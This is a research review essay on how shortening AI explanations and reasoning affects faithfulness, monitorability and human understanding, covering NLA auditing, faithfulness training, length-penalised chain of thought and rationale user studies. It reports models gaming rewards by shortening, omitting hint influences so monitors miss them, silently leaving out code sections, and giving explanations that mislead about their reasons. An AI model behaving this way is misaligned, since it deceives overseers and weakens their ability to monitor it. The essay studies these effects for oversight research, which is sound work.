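Much of an ordinary NLA explanation is evidently unnecessary for rebuilding the activation. syvb suggests that some of it survives partly because the KL penalty favours the original style. The experiment doesn't distinguish between explanations that got shorter through tighter wording and those that got shorter by dropping claims. Shortening "The text appears to be a formal narrative set in the English countryside" to "formal narrative, English countryside" saves a reader time and loses almost nothing. If the verbalizer dropped the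 sentence instead, the reader would no longer learn what kind of text it was. Listing the claims in each version and counting how many survive would show how much of the 40% came from each kind of shortening.

Even with such a count, FVE would be a poor guide to which claims a person needs. It measures how much of the activation's variation a description recovers, and an auditor investigating whether a model has hidden goals or behaves differently under test may need facts that account for very little of that variation. Suppose a model's activation represents the input as a likely safety test, and mentioning this takes eight tokens and raises FVE by 0.01. At a λ of 0.001, the penalty for those tokens is 0.008, so the phrase stays. At 0.002, the penalty is 0.016, so leaving the phrase out gives a higher reward. Repeating the input's final token would add far more to the reward, although the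 auditor can already see that token.

In the Qwen2.5-7B experiments, a reconstructor trained on direct quotations had an FVE of 0.81 when it received the exact last 64 tokens of the input, compared with 0.70 for ordinary explanations. An auditor would learn nothing new from such a quotation. The same group also warm-started an NLA with summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. After reinforcement learning, its FVE was 0.68, almost as high as the ordinary NLA's, but only 0.7% of its claims were accurate, compared with 7.6%. Both accuracy figures are far below those for Opus 4.6, so a small model may exaggerate the problem, but the experiments still show that a reconstructor can work well with text that would mislead a person.

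Auditors have found NLA explanations useful at their full length. Some early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in other languages, including Russian. The explanations referred to the user's supposed native language well before the model switched languages, which led researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In a separate test, an auditor had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one. The auditor was itself a language model, so this result does not measure what a person can do with the text.

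The decisive clue in that test was often a phrase linking an odd habit, such as adding chocolate to recipes, to known biases in reward models. syvb did not test whether shorter explanations preserve such clues. Repeating the auditing test with penalised NLAs could help answer this, since a fall in the success rate would reveal a loss not reflected in FVE.

A length penalty could also distort measurements based on the explanations. To estimate how often Opus 4.6 suspects that it is being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take explanations for 50 tokens in a response and count the response if any of them refers to a test. Anthropic reports rates of 26% on a well-known coding benchmark and below 1% on ordinary conversations. Shorter explanations have less room to mention a test, so a penalty could lower both rates even if the model under study had not changed. Comparisons would be safest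 between explanations produced with the same penalty.

A 500-token explanation is about 375 words long and takes about a minute and a half to read at 240 words a minute. Reading one for every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 260 hours, and making the explanations 40% shorter would save more than 100 of those hours. In practice, auditors sample a few tokens or have another model search the explanations. The experiments did not compare how quickly or accurately people understand the longer and shorter versions.

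syvb has since tried an approach that lets the reader choose the length. *NLA ordered-features* trains a verbalizer to list about ten features from most to least important. During training, the program cuts the list at a random point and rewards what remains, so the most valuable features have to come first. A person in a hurry could read two features and an auditor all ten. But the ranking still depends on what helps the reconstructor, so a suspicion of being tested could come last on the list.

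## Shorter reasoning and faithfulness in reinforcement learning

A reward for faithfulness, like a reward for precision, can shorten explanations without measuring their length. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for naming what had changed their answers and leaving out what had not. The models' explanations became both shorter and more faithful, which complicates the view that a faithful explanation has to be long. Experiments that directly penalise the length of a model's reasoning give conflicting results, partly because they measure faithfulness in different ways.

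### Mentioning a factor only if it mattered

Cheah and colleagues change one thing in a question and see whether the model's answer changes. In their example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model is asked whether Jordan wants (A) to be helpful or (B) to take credit. It chooses A. They then add the word "secretly" before "stays late". If the model now chooses B, that word must have caused the change, since nothing else in the question is different.

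The model then explains its answer to the altered question. It gets a reward of 1 if it mentions an insertion that changed the answer, or leaves out one that didn't. Otherwise it gets 0. The explanations here are paraphrased or invented:

| | Mentions "secretly" | Leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes to B | 1: "Working secretly suggests a wish for credit" | 0: "Staying late is generous" |
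| Answer stays A | 0: "Staying late is generous, even if done secretly" | 1: "Staying late is generous" |

Some earlier tests covered only the top row, so a model could pass them by mentioning everything. The bottom row makes that strategy fail, but it also penalises some useful statements. A reader might like to know that "secretly" had little influence on the model, but a program detects mentions by matching forms of the inserted word, so "the word 'secretly' made no difference" would count as an irrelevant mention.

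### The Phi-CCT metric

To evaluate a model, Cheah and colleagues use Phi-CCT, the correlation across a whole dataset between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it:

Phi-CCT = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FN)(FP + TN)(TP + FP)(FN + TN)]

TP counts the influential insertions that explanations mention, and FN counts those they omit. FP and TN are the corresponding counts for insertions without influence. Suppose that 50 of 100 insertions change the answer, and the explanations mention 42 of these and 8 of the others. The score is (42 × 42 − 8 × 8) / 2,500 = 0.68. A score of 1 means that mentions match influence perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated to it.

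The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Some insertions were single words, and others were opinions in favour of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The models trained on questions about social situations and about whether one sentence implies another. The table gives their scores on new questions from these tasks and on two tasks that they had not trained on:

| Insertion | Model | Before training | After training | Held-out tasks, after training |
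|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | Llama | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.246 |
| Opinions | Qwen | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.691 |
| Random words | Llama | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.070 |
| Random words | Qwen | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.093 |

The scores for opinions may overstate how well the models can detect influences on their answers. An opinion names an answer, and the model sees its own answer before explaining it. It could score well by mentioning the opinion whenever the two match, without detecting what influenced its choice. A random word doesn't name an answer, which may be why training on random words hardly carried over to the held-out tasks, where the margin of error was about 0.07. Cheah and colleagues did not test this possibility.

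Training on one type of insertion helped little with the other. Llama had the largest such gain on the training tasks, rising from 0.048 to 0.178 on random words after training on opinions. Cheah and colleagues describe this as transfer from random words to opinions, but their detailed results show a score of only 0.057 in that direction. Qwen's score on random words did not improve after training on opinions.

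They also trained models only to predict, yes or no, whether an insertion had changed their answer. For Qwen with random-word insertions, the correlation between predicted and actual changes rose from 0.24 to 0.55. These models still failed to mention the influences when they explained their answers, so a model can learn to detect an influence without learning to disclose it.

### Why the explanations got shorter

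After training with the mention reward, explanations were shorter, especially those that did not mention the insertion. As with precision-type scores, extra sentences risk an irrelevant mention, and they cannot raise the reward when the model detects no influence. One example is a question about what Remy should have done before being hit by a car, where the inserted word "balanced" has no effect. The original Qwen model used 36 words to explain that Remy should have looked both ways. The model trained on random words used 27, and the one trained on opinions used 18. All three earned the full reward.

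Some of the shortening may have other causes. Leaving out a mention saves the words it would take, so comparing explanations with and without one exaggerates the difference in length. Reinforcement learning can also shorten text when the reward covers only correctness. When Arora and Zanette (2025) trained a model this way in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, its average response to a set of mathematics problems fell from 4,044 tokens to 3,340. A comparison model trained on an unrelated reward would show how much of the shortening the mention reward caused, but Cheah and colleagues did not train one.

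They checked for two ways of gaming the reward. A model might never mention the insertion, so they balanced the data to make half of the insertions influential. A model that never mentioned insertions would then earn an average reward of only 0.5 and a Phi-CCT of 0. A model might also copy large parts of the question so that the inserted word appears in its explanation. They measured the share of each explanation's words that also occurred in the question and found no significant increase among correct mentions.

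They had listed shortening as a third possible form of gaming, and this one did occur. They call it a "risk-averse" strategy and warn that it may leave out context that people need for oversight. In one of their examples, shortening also lowered the reward. Inserting the word "educated" changed the answer to the question of whether a scene with two window cleaners shows "several educated people". The original Qwen model's explanation was 61 words long and included "educated". The model trained on random words used 32 words and wrote that the scene gives no information about the people's "education level". A person would probably accept that as a mention of the inserted word, but the program did not.

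Another weakness of the scores is that the experimenters recorded which insertions changed the original model's answers but did not update these records during training. If training changed the model's answers, the model may have earned rewards for explaining decisions it would no longer make. The paper is inconsistent about whether the final evaluation used the old answers or new ones.

### One-word explanations

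Training on one-word explanations can also improve faithfulness. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, blanked out each word of a text in turn to find the one that most affected a model's prediction. They then trained the model to name that word, such as "hate" in a complaint about waking up early. An explanation passed their test if blanking out the named word changed the prediction. On a set of tweets, the share that passed rose from 14.0% to 25.5% for the larger of two models. When the model could name any number of words, the same training raised the share from 23.4% to 43.5%.

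They compared explanations of equal length where possible, because this score, like comprehensiveness, tends to rise with length. The experiment also suggests a lower limit on length. For this model, the word their search picked as most influential changed the prediction in only 30% of cases, so most predictions depended on more than one word.

### Penalising length in mathematics training

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text helps the model reach its answer, and people also read it as an explanation. Developers shorten it mainly to save computation, but shortening it might remove the steps that reveal what drove the answer.

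In August 2026, two researchers published an experiment in which a length penalty seemed to make reasoning more faithful. They trained Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B, an Nvidia model, on about 2,400 mathematics problems. They used Arora and Zanette's reward, which penalises only correct answers:

reward = correct × (1 − α × σ(z))

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and z is how many standard deviations longer a response is than the average correct response to the same problem. The function σ turns z into a number between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With an α of 0.4, a correct response of average length earns 0.80, one a standard deviation shorter earns 0.89, and one a standard deviation longer earns 0.71. A wrong answer earns 0, so any correct response scores higher.

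GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences in reward, would partly defeat this design. Arora and Zanette show that it can give the shortest response the same score whatever α is. Accuracy dropped sharply when they trained with the division, so they left it out, as did the August researchers. The choice of α still matters. In Arora and Zanette's 7-billion-parameter model, an α of 0.1 shortened responses by 30% and lowered accuracy from 93.3% to 92.1%. An α of 0.4 shortened them by 57% and lowered accuracy to 83.3%.

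The August researchers measured faithfulness on a separate set of 5,000 multiple-choice questions. The model answered each one without a hint and then with one, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours a particular option. If the model switched to the hinted option, another language model judged whether the reasoning used the hint as a reason for the answer. The share of switched answers judged to do so rose with stronger penalties and more training steps. It increased roughly in line with the reduction in length. The most compressed version of Qwen3-4B wrote about 15% as much as the original.

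The original model's shorter responses might already have been more faithful, and the penalty might simply have produced more of them. To test this, the researchers grouped responses by length and calculated how faithful the trained model would be overall if each group were as faithful as it was in the original model. For example, suppose that half of the original model's responses are short, and that 60% of the short ones and 40% of the long ones are faithful, for an overall rate of 50%. If 80% of the trained model's responses are short, the change in lengths alone would raise the rate to 56%. If the observed rate were 65%, the change in lengths would not explain 9 points of the 15-point increase.

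The experiment left about 59% of the increase unexplained for the strongest penalty tested this way. The trained models' responses were also more faithful than the original model's responses of the same length, and the researchers found no convincing reason for this. Faithfulness peaked at about the same length in every version of Qwen3-4B, so a penalty that pushed responses well below that length might reduce it.

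In a follow-up test, they asked each model whether the hint had significantly influenced its answer. They also asked the question in reverse, to allow for a tendency to say yes. When the reasoning had mentioned the hint, models trained with the penalty were more likely to report relying on it.

The penalty had side effects. The researchers asked the original and penalised versions of Qwen3-4B to count the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text that contained one. The original model was right 94% of the time because it checked every word. The penalised model was right 84% of the time, and in half of its errors it had checked whole paragraphs at once. When asked to edit a program and return all of it, the penalised model often made the important change but left out later sections that needed no editing. Its reasoning did not reveal the omission, even though its reasoning about hints had become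 more faithful. It also refused fraudulent requests more tersely, but a comparison on 100 ordinary chat requests showed almost no difference.

### Why the findings conflict

Arora and Zanette reported that a length penalty makes reasoning less faithful. They counted reasoning as faithful if it contained keywords such as "Stanford" or "professor". The August researchers nearly reproduced that result when they also counted keywords. But when they applied their own standard to the models Arora and Zanette had trained, faithfulness rose with the penalty.

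A response such as "The professor favours B, but I should work it out myself", followed by the answer B, meets the keyword standard but not the stricter one, because it mentions the hint without giving it as a reason. If a length penalty removes such sentences, the keyword score falls but the stricter score does not. The position of the hint in the question also had a large effect on the scores. *Lie to Me* (2026), a comparison of hint tests across families of reasoning models, likewise treats keyword-based rates as rough indications, and cites evidence that different ways of classifying the same responses disagree systematically.

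Even the stricter standard covers only responses that switched to the hinted option. If training changes which questions make a model switch, the rates before and after training are measured on different sets of questions, and that difference could explain some of the apparent improvement.

Another experiment found the opposite even after allowing for length. According to NeuronFeed, a website that summarised it, compressing the models' reasoning cut the rate at which a monitor detected misleading hints from 69% to 49% for Qwen3-14B and from 60% to 48% for the 4-billion-parameter version. The experimenters also deleted random sentences from uncompressed reasoning until it was as short as the compressed reasoning. The compressed reasoning still mentioned hints much less often, so the training had removed more of these mentions than random deletion would.

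### Three kinds of length pressure

A broader comparison suggests that the effect depends on the kind of penalty, the model and the test. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on mathematics problems with three kinds of length pressure. The first is a fixed limit that cuts responses off, and an unfinished response usually receives no reward. The second sets a target number of tokens in the prompt and penalises any deviation from it. The third is a relative reward, developed for Kimi, that favours responses shorter than others to the same problem.

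They measured faithfulness by simulatability, using other language models to predict each model's answers to related questions. The gain is a percentage of the largest possible gain, as in Mayne and colleagues' work. Consistency is how often a model gives its most common answer when asked the same question ten times.

| Model and length pressure | Reduction in length | Simulatability gain | Consistency |
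|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fixed limit | 42% | 29.8% → 29.6% | 90.9% → 91.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, relative reward | 65% | 29.8% → 33.1% | 90.9% → 90.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, relative reward | 75% | 32.7% → 23.0% | 89.1% → 84.9% |
| Olmo3-7B, fixed limit | 29% | 38.4% → 38.5% | 91.9% → 91.5% |
| Olmo3-7B, 1,000-token target | About 70% | 38.4% → 21.3% | 91.9% → 84.4% |

The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations tested. But changes in the gain correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46). If a model answers the same question differently each time, no explanation can make it fully predictable.

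Olmo3-7B's diabetes predictions show how this happens. The original model answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the others, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After training with the 1,000-token target, it answered yes 91% of the time for diabetic patients, but also about half the time for prediabetic patients and a quarter of the time for patients with normal glucose. Its reasoning for prediabetic patients still presented glucose as the main risk factor. The simulatability gain on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%, mainly because the model no longer followed the rule its reasoning described.

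Inconsistency accounts for only part of the loss, an estimated 24% to 80% across the 11 combinations. When a related question led the model to a different answer, reading the original reasoning made the predictions 2 to 3 points less accurate even before training. After training, the predictions lost a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 combinations.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested monitorability, scored from 0 to 1, meaning whether a language model that reads only the reasoning can tell that something in the question influenced the answer. When the influence was the user's views, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, although some reasoning was 70% shorter. Acknowledging such an influence may take only one sentence, which even short reasoning has room for.

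Misleading cues in medical questions became harder to detect under heavy compression. With a 512-token target, scores fell by more than 0.2 for all three models. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the cue. Among its responses that gave the cued answer, the monitor classified 40% as ignoring the cue in their reasoning, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue as if it merely confirmed a medical argument, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect".

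Cheah and colleagues gave full reward to a similar sentence. In one of their examples, a colleague's opinion changed Qwen3-8B's answer to C, and the trained model's explanation ended by stating that the colleague's answer of C was correct. The program found the word "colleague" and counted it as a mention, but a reader would conclude that the model had reached C independently. A model can therefore have a high Phi-CCT and still give explanations that mislead people about why it chose an answer.

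These experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems, and tested only a few kinds of influence. Lewis-Lim and colleagues wanted to include long tasks in which a model pursues a hidden objective, but even 32-billion-parameter models could not complete them reliably.

No people took part as predictors or monitors either. For Qwen3-8B, the relative reward cut the reasoning from about 1,000 tokens to 350, which would save a person roughly two minutes of reading per answer. Simulatability also rose, but the predictors were three language models, and a person might need some of the steps that those models didn't.

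## LimitedInk: what readers understood at five rationale lengths

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested explanation length on people rather than language models in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* They built LimitedInk, a model that classifies a text from a fixed share of its words and presents those words as an extractive rationale. Workers then guessed the classification from 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of a movie review. They did badly at 10% and improved until about 40%. This is good evidence against always choosing the shortest rationale a machine can use, but it doesn't help much in deciding how long a written explanation should be.

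### The shortest sufficient rationale

Developers of extractive models have usually looked for the shortest part of a text that still produces the same prediction. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two models together to do this. A generator selects words, and an encoder predicts the label from those words alone. If a beer review gives five stars for appearance, for example, the rationale might be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty:

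penalty = λ₁ × (words kept) + λ₂ × (breaks)

The λ₁ term adds a fixed penalty for each kept word. The λ₂ term penalises breaks, which are points where a kept word meets a dropped one. Ten words in a single phrase have two breaks and ten isolated words have 20, so λ₂ favours phrases.

Lei and colleagues did not test whether people understand short rationales better. They wrote, "We will assume that a short selection is interpretable", and focused on keeping the selection sufficient for the encoder. They checked whether the selected words came from sentences about the right aspect of the beer, and 96% did for appearance.

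Later developers changed the penalty but kept the assumption. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, charged only for words beyond a set share of the text, d:

length term = max(0, length ratio − d)

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, instead gave every sentence the same target probability of selection and penalised probabilities above or below it. On movie reviews, with a target of 40%, their classifier scored 84.0, compared with 91.0 for one that read the whole review. Removing the penalty lowered the score to 78.2. They suggest that the penalty helps a model generalise to new texts, so penalising length can sometimes improve a model's score.

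### Keeping a fixed share of the words

Shen and colleagues use a positive sentence about a film to show how short rationales can mislead. A model that keeps 20% of the words classifies the sentence correctly, but it relies on "life-affirming" and leaves out the "not" before it. A reader who sees only the kept words will guess the right label but misunderstand what the writer meant.

LimitedInk also has one part that selects words and another that classifies the text from them. Its training minimises

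prediction error + λ₁ × (breaks) + λ₂ × (distance from the target length)

A program measures the distance by sorting the words' selection scores, which lie between 0 and 1, and comparing them with an ideal list. For a ten-word sentence and a target of 20%, the ideal list is eight zeros and two ones. The penalty is the same for keeping three words as for keeping one, so going below the target does not reduce it.

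LimitedInk also chooses words as a set to let the surrounding words influence the choice, whereas many earlier models decide on each word separately. This should make it more likely to select "not" together with "life-affirming".

Shen and colleagues trained one version of LimitedInk for each of the five lengths. On movie reviews, the best version scored 0.90, compared with 0.91 for a classifier that read the full text and 0.84 for the method of Paranjape and colleagues. But this version kept half of the text. LimitedInk's classifier did not do best with 10% or 20% of the text on any of five datasets.

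The selections also agreed with human annotations about as well as those of earlier models, but that agreement was weak. On movie reviews, the best version selected 50% of the words that annotators had marked, the same share that a random half of each review would include on average.

### The experiment

The researchers randomly chose 100 movie reviews that the model had classified correctly and extracted five rationales from each, one at each length. As a control, they took random phrases from the same reviews, matching each rationale's word count and roughly matching its number of separate fragments. People usually guess better when they see more words, even random ones, so a useful rationale has to improve their guesses more than random text of the same length does.

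Workers saw the excerpts with ellipses of random length in the gaps, so they could not tell how long the review was. They guessed whether the full review was positive or negative, then rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

Shen and colleagues divided 200 qualified workers into ten groups and the reviews into 20 batches of five so that no worker would see the same review twice. A worker who saw several of a review's ten versions could have pieced it together. For each batch, every group received one version of each review, with one review at each length. Five groups received LimitedInk rationales and the other five received random phrases.

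The plan was for 1,400 assignments of five reviews each. 110 workers completed 1,169 of them, making 5,845 guesses, or roughly 585 for each method at each length.

Jain and colleagues report that these reviews average 728 words, so the five excerpts in an assignment would contain about 1,090 words. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take four and a half minutes, and an assignment paid $0.20, so workers had a reason to skim.

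### Accuracy at each length

Shen and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.61 for LimitedInk and 0.63 for random phrases at a rationale length of 10%. Confidence was also no higher with LimitedInk. The table shows the percentages of negative and positive reviews that workers labelled correctly, along with the simple mean of the two.

| Share of text | LimitedInk: negative | LimitedInk: positive | LimitedInk: average | Random: negative | Random: positive | Random: average |
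|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 58 | 57 | 57 | 70 | 63.5 |
| 20% | 61 | 77 | 69 | 60 | 74 | 67 |
| 30% | 76 | 78 | 77 | 61 | 78 | 69.5 |
| 40% | 76 | 85 | 80.5 | 63 | 79 | 71 |
| 50% | 78 | 84 | 81 | 63 | 84 | 73.5 |

As LimitedInk's rationales grew from 10% to 50% of the text, each extra tenth added 12 points, then 8, then 3.5, then 0.5. For an average review, each extra tenth takes about 18 seconds to read, though the experiment did not measure how long workers actually took. Going from 10% to 20% therefore seems well worth the time, but going from 40% to 50% does not.

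The averages for random phrases rise with each increase in length, by ten points in all, although Shen and colleagues describe them as having no apparent trend. Some of LimitedInk's improvement therefore comes from showing more text.

At rationale lengths of 30% and above, LimitedInk's advantage over random phrases comes mostly from negative reviews, where it leads by 13 to 15 points. On positive reviews, it leads by 6 points at 40% and has no lead at 30% or 50%. A likely reason is that negative reviews often contain praise. Paranjape and colleagues describe a negative review of a film about the pig Babe that their classifier mistook for a positive one. The review begins by praising the previous film in the series. Random phrases from such a review could easily mislead a reader, whereas a good selection would include the criticism.

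### Missing answers at 10%

The reported two-point gap at the 10% length is too small to show that LimitedInk's rationales were worse than random phrases. The standard error of the difference would be about 2.8 points even if all the guesses were independent, which they were not, because each worker made about ten guesses at this length on average.

Shen and colleagues report a significant difference (p = 0.02) in the labels that workers chose, coded as 1 for positive and 2 for negative. The average was 1.24 for LimitedInk and 1.32 for random phrases. Comparing average labels cannot show whether accuracy differed. If half the reviews are positive, workers who label every review positive and workers who label every review negative will both be right half the time, although their average labels are 1 and 2.

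If every answer were 1 or 2, the standard deviation for an average of 1.24 would be at most 0.43, but the reported value is 0.71. The difference probably comes from a third option in the workers' form, "It's an Empty Input". If the researchers coded it as 0, the averages and standard deviations imply that workers chose it for about 16% of the LimitedInk rationales and 4% of the random phrases. The per-class results imply nearly the same percentages, assuming equal numbers of positive and negative reviews.

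LimitedInk's disadvantage disappears when the answers in which workers chose no label are left out. When workers chose a label, they were right 66% to 70% of the time with LimitedInk, depending on the label, and 66% to 67% of the time with random phrases. LimitedInk did worse at the 10% length because workers more often chose no label.

The published results don't show whether this result came from a technical fault that left the screen blank or from workers seeing a few words and finding them useless. Only the second would be a real failure of very short rationales. The form included a note to workers that empty reviews usually came from data-processing errors.

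The published accuracy of 0.61 is also inconsistent with the per-class results, since 56% and 58% cannot average to 61%. If the per-class results are correct, random phrases lead by 6.5 points, nearly all because of the missing answers. By either figure, LimitedInk's 10% rationales did not help people more than random phrases did, which casts doubt on the assumption, but the evidence that they helped less is much weaker.

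### What the 40% figure depends on

Shen and colleagues suggest that people need about 40% of a review, and contrast this with the 10% to 30% that most earlier studies extracted. The gap is smaller for this collection of reviews, where Paranjape and colleagues used 40% and Jain and colleagues used 30%.

An earlier experiment by Jain and colleagues also suggests that how long a rationale must be depends on who or what selects the words. They showed people rationales from 100 movie reviews and took the majority answer of three readers for each. The model-selected and random rationales contained about 30% of the text, as did the human-selected ones on average.

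| Words shown | Accuracy | Readability (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by people | 99% | 3.82 |
| Selected by their model, one block | 92% | 3.88 |
| Selected by their model, scattered | 87% | 3.63 |
| Random, one block | 84% | 3.80 |
| Random, scattered | 65% | 2.07 |

When people selected the words, 30% was almost always enough, so the 40% figure describes LimitedInk's selections rather than what readers generally need. However, majority voting raises accuracy, so these percentages are not directly comparable with LimitedInk's. If three readers are each right 77% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority will be right 87% of the time.

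Showing random words in one block instead of scattering them raised accuracy by 19 points, while replacing a random block with a model-selected one added only 8. Fragmentation may therefore partly explain the poor result at 10% in the later experiment. LimitedInk favours phrases, but its rationales still consist of separate pieces, and a few words between ellipses can be hard to interpret. In one example from the instructions to workers, the only visible text is a remark about an actor trying his hand at writing and a fragment naming two of his earlier films, neither of which indicates whether the reviewer liked the new film.

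The task is also a weak test of understanding. A reader who sees "life-affirming" and guesses "positive" gets full credit, although Shen and colleagues warn about this very misunderstanding. They used only reviews that the model had classified correctly, so the right answer was always the same whether readers judged the reviewer's opinion or predicted the model's output. The experiment therefore could not show whether readers understood the model or would have noticed its mistakes. Other tasks may need more context than a choice between positive and negative, and the researchers note that they tested only movie reviews and one model.

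### Deletion and rewriting

LimitedInk shortens a text by deleting words, while a length penalty on a generated rationale encourages a model to rewrite. The restaurant review at the start contains the words "our waiter could not have been kinder". Deleting two of the seven words can give "waiter could have been kinder", which turns praise into a complaint. A rewrite of the same length, "the waiter was very kind", keeps the meaning. Rewriting can also replace an unclear pronoun with a name, which helped the written summaries that Inoue and colleagues tested.

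Deletion has an advantage over generation in faithfulness. LimitedInk's classifier sees only the kept words, so the rationale contains everything the classifier used. A generated rationale usually lacks this guarantee. As Jain and colleagues point out, though, knowing which words the classifier used doesn't explain why the model selected them or how it used them.

Rewriting can also make a text harder to check against its source. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) compared seven systems that answer questions with citations, ranging from lists of quotations to freely written answers. People rated the answers further from quotation as much as 200% more useful, but took up to three times as long to verify the cited information. Readers have to check that a quotation is not out of context and, if it has been rewritten, that the new wording is also accurate.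 The same extra step applies to rewritten explanations of a model's decisions, although the study did not test these.

Software can also reduce how much people need to read without removing any text. In *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents*, Gu, Arawjo and colleagues (2024) displayed less important words in lighter shades of grey. They chose these words so that the darkest text still formed grammatical sentences, and readers could look at the grey words for more detail. In a test with 18 people, readers preferred this method to one that faded words according to their frequency, and they answered comprehension questions more efficiently with it. Gu and colleagues argue that keeping the full text visible helps readers recover from a bad selection, because readers of a summary can't see what it left out.

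Highlighting has a similar advantage. In *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers* (2022), raters judged whether a system's answer to a question was correct according to a passage. Without a rationale, they took a median of 322 seconds. Highlighting the rationale saved 21 seconds and raised accuracy, with an estimated effect that would bring a rater from 80% correct to about 84%. Highlights and written clarifications together saved 36 seconds, but neither speed nor accuracy differed significantly from highlighting alone. So short selections can help people when they can still see the rest of the text, which LimitedInk's workers never could.

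People may still dislike highlighting as an explanation. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) asked people about explanations of fake-review decisions, and the vast majority judged highlighted words negatively. A few valued them for quick reading, and several suggested combining them with prose. These preferences are not evidence of comprehension.

### Evidence for written explanations

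No direct replication of the LimitedInk experiment appears to have been published by late 2026, and developers have continued to assume that shorter rationales are easier for people to understand. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023), for example, describes the usual penalties on length and breaks in the selected text as a way to make rationales "human-intelligible".

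Shen and colleagues recommended that future models adapt the rationale length to each text. The method in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) already did this, up to a fixed maximum. On one set of reading-comprehension passages, it made rationales about 20 words shorter on average, and most did not reach the maximum. But the method chooses the length from the model's outputs, so it doesn't test how much text a person needs.

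LimitedInk suggests that text sufficient for a machine may be insufficient for a person, which probably applies to written explanations too. If the researchers selected only correctly classified reviews at every length, the classifier labeled each one correctly from 10% of the words, while people given the same words failed about four times in ten. A developer who shortens generated rationales until a machine's score begins to fall could cut too much for human readers.

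The 40% figure does not apply to written explanations. Ten per cent of an average movie review is about 73 words, nearly twice the length of the 40-word restaurant explanation. Fragments of that total length convey very little, but a writer could easily state the reviewer's verdict and main reasons in the same space. The experiment therefore neither supports nor undermines GraphNarrator's length ratios.

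*Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested generated rationales on people but did not vary their length. Workers answered a question, read a language model's rationale and answered again. A rationale counted as useful only if the majority answer changed from wrong to right. On yes/no questions that require several facts, 18% of rationales met this standard. For another 35%, the majority answer was wrong after workers read the rationale. For the remaining 47%, the majority answer was right both before and after, so the test could not show whether the rationale had helped.

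Concise rationales tended to be more useful, but no single property was enough to predict usefulness. People judged conciseness by the lack of redundant information, not by word count. The correlation is therefore some evidence for removing repetition, but it doesn't support leaving out facts.

A rationale can also score well on this measure by giving false reasons that lead to the right answer. One 14-word rationale helped workers correctly decide that Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, even though it dated the movement to the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early.

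## User studies that vary how much an explanation says

Workers in the LimitedInk study read scattered fragments of a review, so short rationales may have failed because they left out facts or because they broke up sentences. In other experiments, which gave people intelligible explanations of different sizes, the smaller ones usually saved time but rarely improved understanding, and people did not consistently prefer them.

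### Contrastive explanations for software agents

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, shortened explanations by narrowing the question from "why this?" to "why this and not that?". A BDI agent is a program that chooses actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, so other software can read the reasons for an action directly from its plans. In one example, an agent picks up its own staff card so that it can get coffee from the office kitchen. The full explanation gives six reasons:

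- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- A staff card was available.
- It had its own card.
- Ann, a colleague with a coffee machine, was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop.

If the user asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, the method drops the reasons that have no bearing on the choice between those two actions. This leaves two reasons, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use that one. Winikoff cites Grice's maxims to argue that one can tell from the question which action the user did not expect, so the steps before that action need no explanation. In a test on 1,000 randomly generated sets of plans, the typical contrastive explanation stopped growing once the full explanation had more than about 10 reasons.

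The human experiment had 104 participants with usable data, in three groups of about 35. One group received contrastive explanations, one received full explanations and one received none. Participants read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone.

At the end, everyone compared both versions for all six scenarios. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. The groups also gave similar ratings for explanation quality and level of detail.

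The versions differed in content as well as length. In one scenario where people preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one explained why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of throwing it. It therefore left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which may have been what people wanted to know. A contrastive explanation is useful only if the reader had the same alternative in mind.

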